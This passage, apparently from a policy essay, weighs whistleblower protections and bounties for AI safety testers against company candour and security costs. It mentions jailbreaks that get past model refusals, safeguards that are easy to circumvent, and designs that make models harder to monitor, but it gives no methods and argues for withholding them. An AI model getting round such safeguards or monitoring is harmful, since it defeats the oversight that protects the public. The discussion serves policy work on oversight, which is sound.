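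AI testers have less to fear from writing frankly than these doctors did, because they record a model's failings rather than their own. Managers who read a bad result and approve the release anyway are most at risk. If whistleblowing makes anyone stop keeping notes, it will probably be those managers, and the company would lose more of its record of why it released the model than of its test data.

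Congress tried to preserve candour in American hospitals with the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. The act generally keeps the analyses that hospitals send to specialist safety organisations out of court, but leaves the original medical records available. It also forbids hospitals from punishing staff who report to those organisations. Similarly, American pilots send reports of near misses to NASA, which removes their names before the aviation regulator sees them. The regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations if the pilot reports promptly. The scheme does not cover accidents or crimes.

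These systems suggest that outside reporting and candour can coexist if the law separates honest mistakes from concealment. They don't show that a bounty would be harmless. The US government rewards people who expose false medical bills, but not nurses who report a colleague's dosing error.

### How punishing reporters destroys trust

The opposite argument also begins with what staff expect. If employees see a colleague lose their job for raising a problem, they keep quiet, and executives hear mostly good news. A credible outside channel gives managers a reason to fix problems, because they know that an employee whose warning is ignored can take it elsewhere. Employees then have a reason to think that telling their manager is worthwhile.

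The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1970 that customers and members of organisations complain more effectively if they can credibly threaten to leave. He also warned that people may not bother to complain if leaving is too easy. An outside channel could likewise make AI employees' internal complaints more effective or discourage them, depending on how much more attractive it is than the internal channel.

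Fear and distrust discourage reporting. Beri and Baker found that fear of retaliation, social pressure and doubt that anyone would act each appeared in 40 to 80 per cent of their cases, even though the people in those cases eventually spoke up. At OpenAI, two employees gave a warning before the Hugging Face break-in. If executives had expected that warning to reach the state Attorney General, they might have weighed the launch schedule differently.

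The two sides in the dispute over the October 2026 dismissals meant different things by trust. OpenAI called the researchers' conduct a "breach of trust" and said it could not do its work without "a high degree of trust", according to ABC News. It meant that it had to be able to rely on staff to protect sensitive information. Korbak and colleagues wanted staff to be able to rely on the company's rules, and wrote that if normal conduct one month could get someone dismissed the next, everyone would be "left guessing where the line is".

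OpenAI denied that its attitude to criticism had changed. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The company also told NPR that the three fired employees had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. If so, keeping them might have made managers less willing to share results with other employees.

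But employees who don't know what the three did can't tell which conduct to avoid. Forlini quotes Jasmine Wang, one of the three, as saying the lesson for those who remained was "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next". An employee who believes that will tell an evaluator as little as possible, even when the company wants a full answer. The researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations, and the memo said the company "strongly" agreed with their recommendations. OpenAI could enforce a published rule, and staff could follow it.

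How staff reacted is harder to establish. The three researchers had left by the time they described frightened colleagues, so their evidence is second-hand. By late November more than two dozen people had described internal debates to Mills, which suggests that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were still willing to talk, at least to a reporter. If employees become more guarded in meetings and more open with journalists, the company loses the chance to fix problems early.

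*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey that put the share of AI workers who stay quiet about safety concerns at 82 per cent and attributed their silence to fear for their reputations. The survey covers a much broader group than the testers at frontier developers, and it doesn't show that the October dismissals caused the silence. Whistleblower laws do little about this fear, because a colleague's low opinion isn't retaliation that a court can reverse.

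### How much candour a company can lose

Both arguments could be right at once, so what matters is the size of each effect. Let d be the share of dangers that staff find and record, h the share of those that the company handles properly, and w the share of the rest that a whistleblower exposes in time. The share of all dangers that someone deals with is then

d × (h + (1 − h) × w).

The table uses invented figures. Staff record 90 per cent of dangers at first, and a reform raises w from 10 to 30 per cent.

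| | Careful company (h = 80%) | Careless company (h = 40%) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers dealt with before the reform | 74% | 41% |
| Dangers dealt with after it, if candour is unchanged | 77% | 52% |
| Level to which d can fall before the reform does harm | 86% | 71% |

The reform's benefit disappears if the share of dangers recorded (d) falls by just over four percentage points at the careful company, or by about nineteen at the careless one. If the threat of a report also led the careful company to handle 85 per cent of its findings properly, d could fall to about 82 per cent there before the reform did harm.

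The worry about trust is therefore reasonable for a developer that already acts on its findings, but weak for one that doesn't. Legislators can't easily tell the two apart and have to write one law for both. They can still choose rules that do little to reduce candour at a careful company.

### Whether a bounty makes it worse

Protecting whistleblowers can reduce cooperation even without a bounty. In Niklas Wallmeier's laboratory game, managers cooperated with employees less often when employees received both immunity and anonymity for every report, true or false. A bounty adds another reason for suspicion, because an engineer who sends a frank memo to ten colleagues would know that any of them might earn millions of dollars by reporting it.

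An award of $2.4 million, the SEC's recent average, would hardly tempt a researcher with a pay package a hundred times larger, but it could strongly tempt a contractor. Managers might therefore exclude contractors first, even though some contractors know the most about how a model fails.

A bounty could also reward testers for staying silent while a problem is still easy to fix. Suppose a tester notices in March that a safety filter is weak and a colleague could repair it in a week. If the bounty is a share of the penalty, the tester might say nothing until the company has released the model and owes a fine. If the programme paid testers only after the company had mishandled their warning, the tester who kept quiet in March would have nothing to claim.

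Giving employees credit for reporting internally, as the SEC does, reduces their incentive to bypass the company. Sending reports to a confidential recipient does less to reduce suspicion inside the company. Colleagues who learn of an investigation will still wonder who started it, and on a small team they may guess correctly. Confidentiality does protect the company from a public scandal if a claim turns out to be wrong, so managers may be less nervous about keeping records.

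A bounty programme probably protects candour best if its scope is narrow. If it pays for suppressed results rather than for all dangerous findings, a frank memo earns an informant nothing as long as the company acts on it and describes it honestly. The memo can even help the company by showing that it took the danger seriously.

Lawyers' worry that a written doubt could become evidence remains, and companies might respond by writing down fewer doubts. A legislature could require developers to keep test logs and records of release decisions, and let an agency treat a missing record as a sign of suppression. It could also copy the hospital rule, which would keep frank analysis out of court but leave the raw results available. The second option has a serious drawback for AI because a broad privilege might hide some of the best evidence against a company, such as the messages in the cyber test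 in which staff call the safeguards easy to circumvent.

Some loss of trust would remain under any of these rules, because people dislike working beside someone who might profit from reporting them. Compensation for lost equity would provoke less suspicion than a bounty, since the whistleblower could not profit from it. If a legislature worries most about candour, it could begin with protection and compensation, then add a bounty only if serious results still went unreported.

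### Security costs

A disclosure can do harm even when everyone involved is honest. It might expose model weights, which let a thief run the model without the developer's safeguards, or research methods that help a competitor or a foreign government build a similar model. It might also contain details of working attacks, such as prompts that get past a model's refusals.

A useful report usually needs little of this material. The table lists what a whistleblower would need to give a competent agency and what they could safely tell the public if they had to.

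| Subject of the report | What the agency needs | What the public can safely know |
|---|---|---|
| The company skipped a test it had promised | The promise and the test schedule | That the company did not run the test |
| A public statement misdescribes a result | The internal summary, with dates and scores | That the two accounts differ |
| Safeguards are easy to circumvent | A way to repeat the jailbreak, preferably on the company's premises | That the safeguards fail, without the method |
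| Model weights are poorly guarded | A description of the weakness | Very little until the company has fixed it |
| A new design makes a model harder to monitor | Some technical detail about the design | The general concern |

An employee can make any of these reports without copying the model's weights. An agency that wants to test the model can demand access from the company. In an example from LawAI, a model gives extremely effective guidance on conventional explosives after a little jailbreaking, and the company misstates the result. An employee could report the misstatement without passing on any bomb-making instructions.

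Reports about monitoring are harder to separate from secrets, because an expert may need to know how the model works to judge the concern. Balesni says he removed sensitive details before sharing a document, which is sensible, but someone without security training may leave in a sensitive detail that looks harmless. For example, attackers who learn only that a model found a flaw in a particular browser would know where to look.

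LawAI recommends a formal government channel for reports, which could ease companies' concerns about protecting their secrets, especially if the law protected no other route. It suggests an agency experienced in handling sensitive AI information, such as the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security if the bureau kept collecting reports from developers. But with only one protected route, whistleblowers whose reports were ignored would have no protection if they took them elsewhere. Congress could add a second secure recipient, such as an inspector general, for reports the first office did not answer by a deadline.

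Outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer restricted access to a dangerous finding to stop spies or to limit how many employees could report it. A developer could log who may read each finding, record the reason for every removal, and let an outside auditor inspect the log. The auditor would not need to read the finding to notice that the company had removed a tester's access the day after the tester objected to a release.
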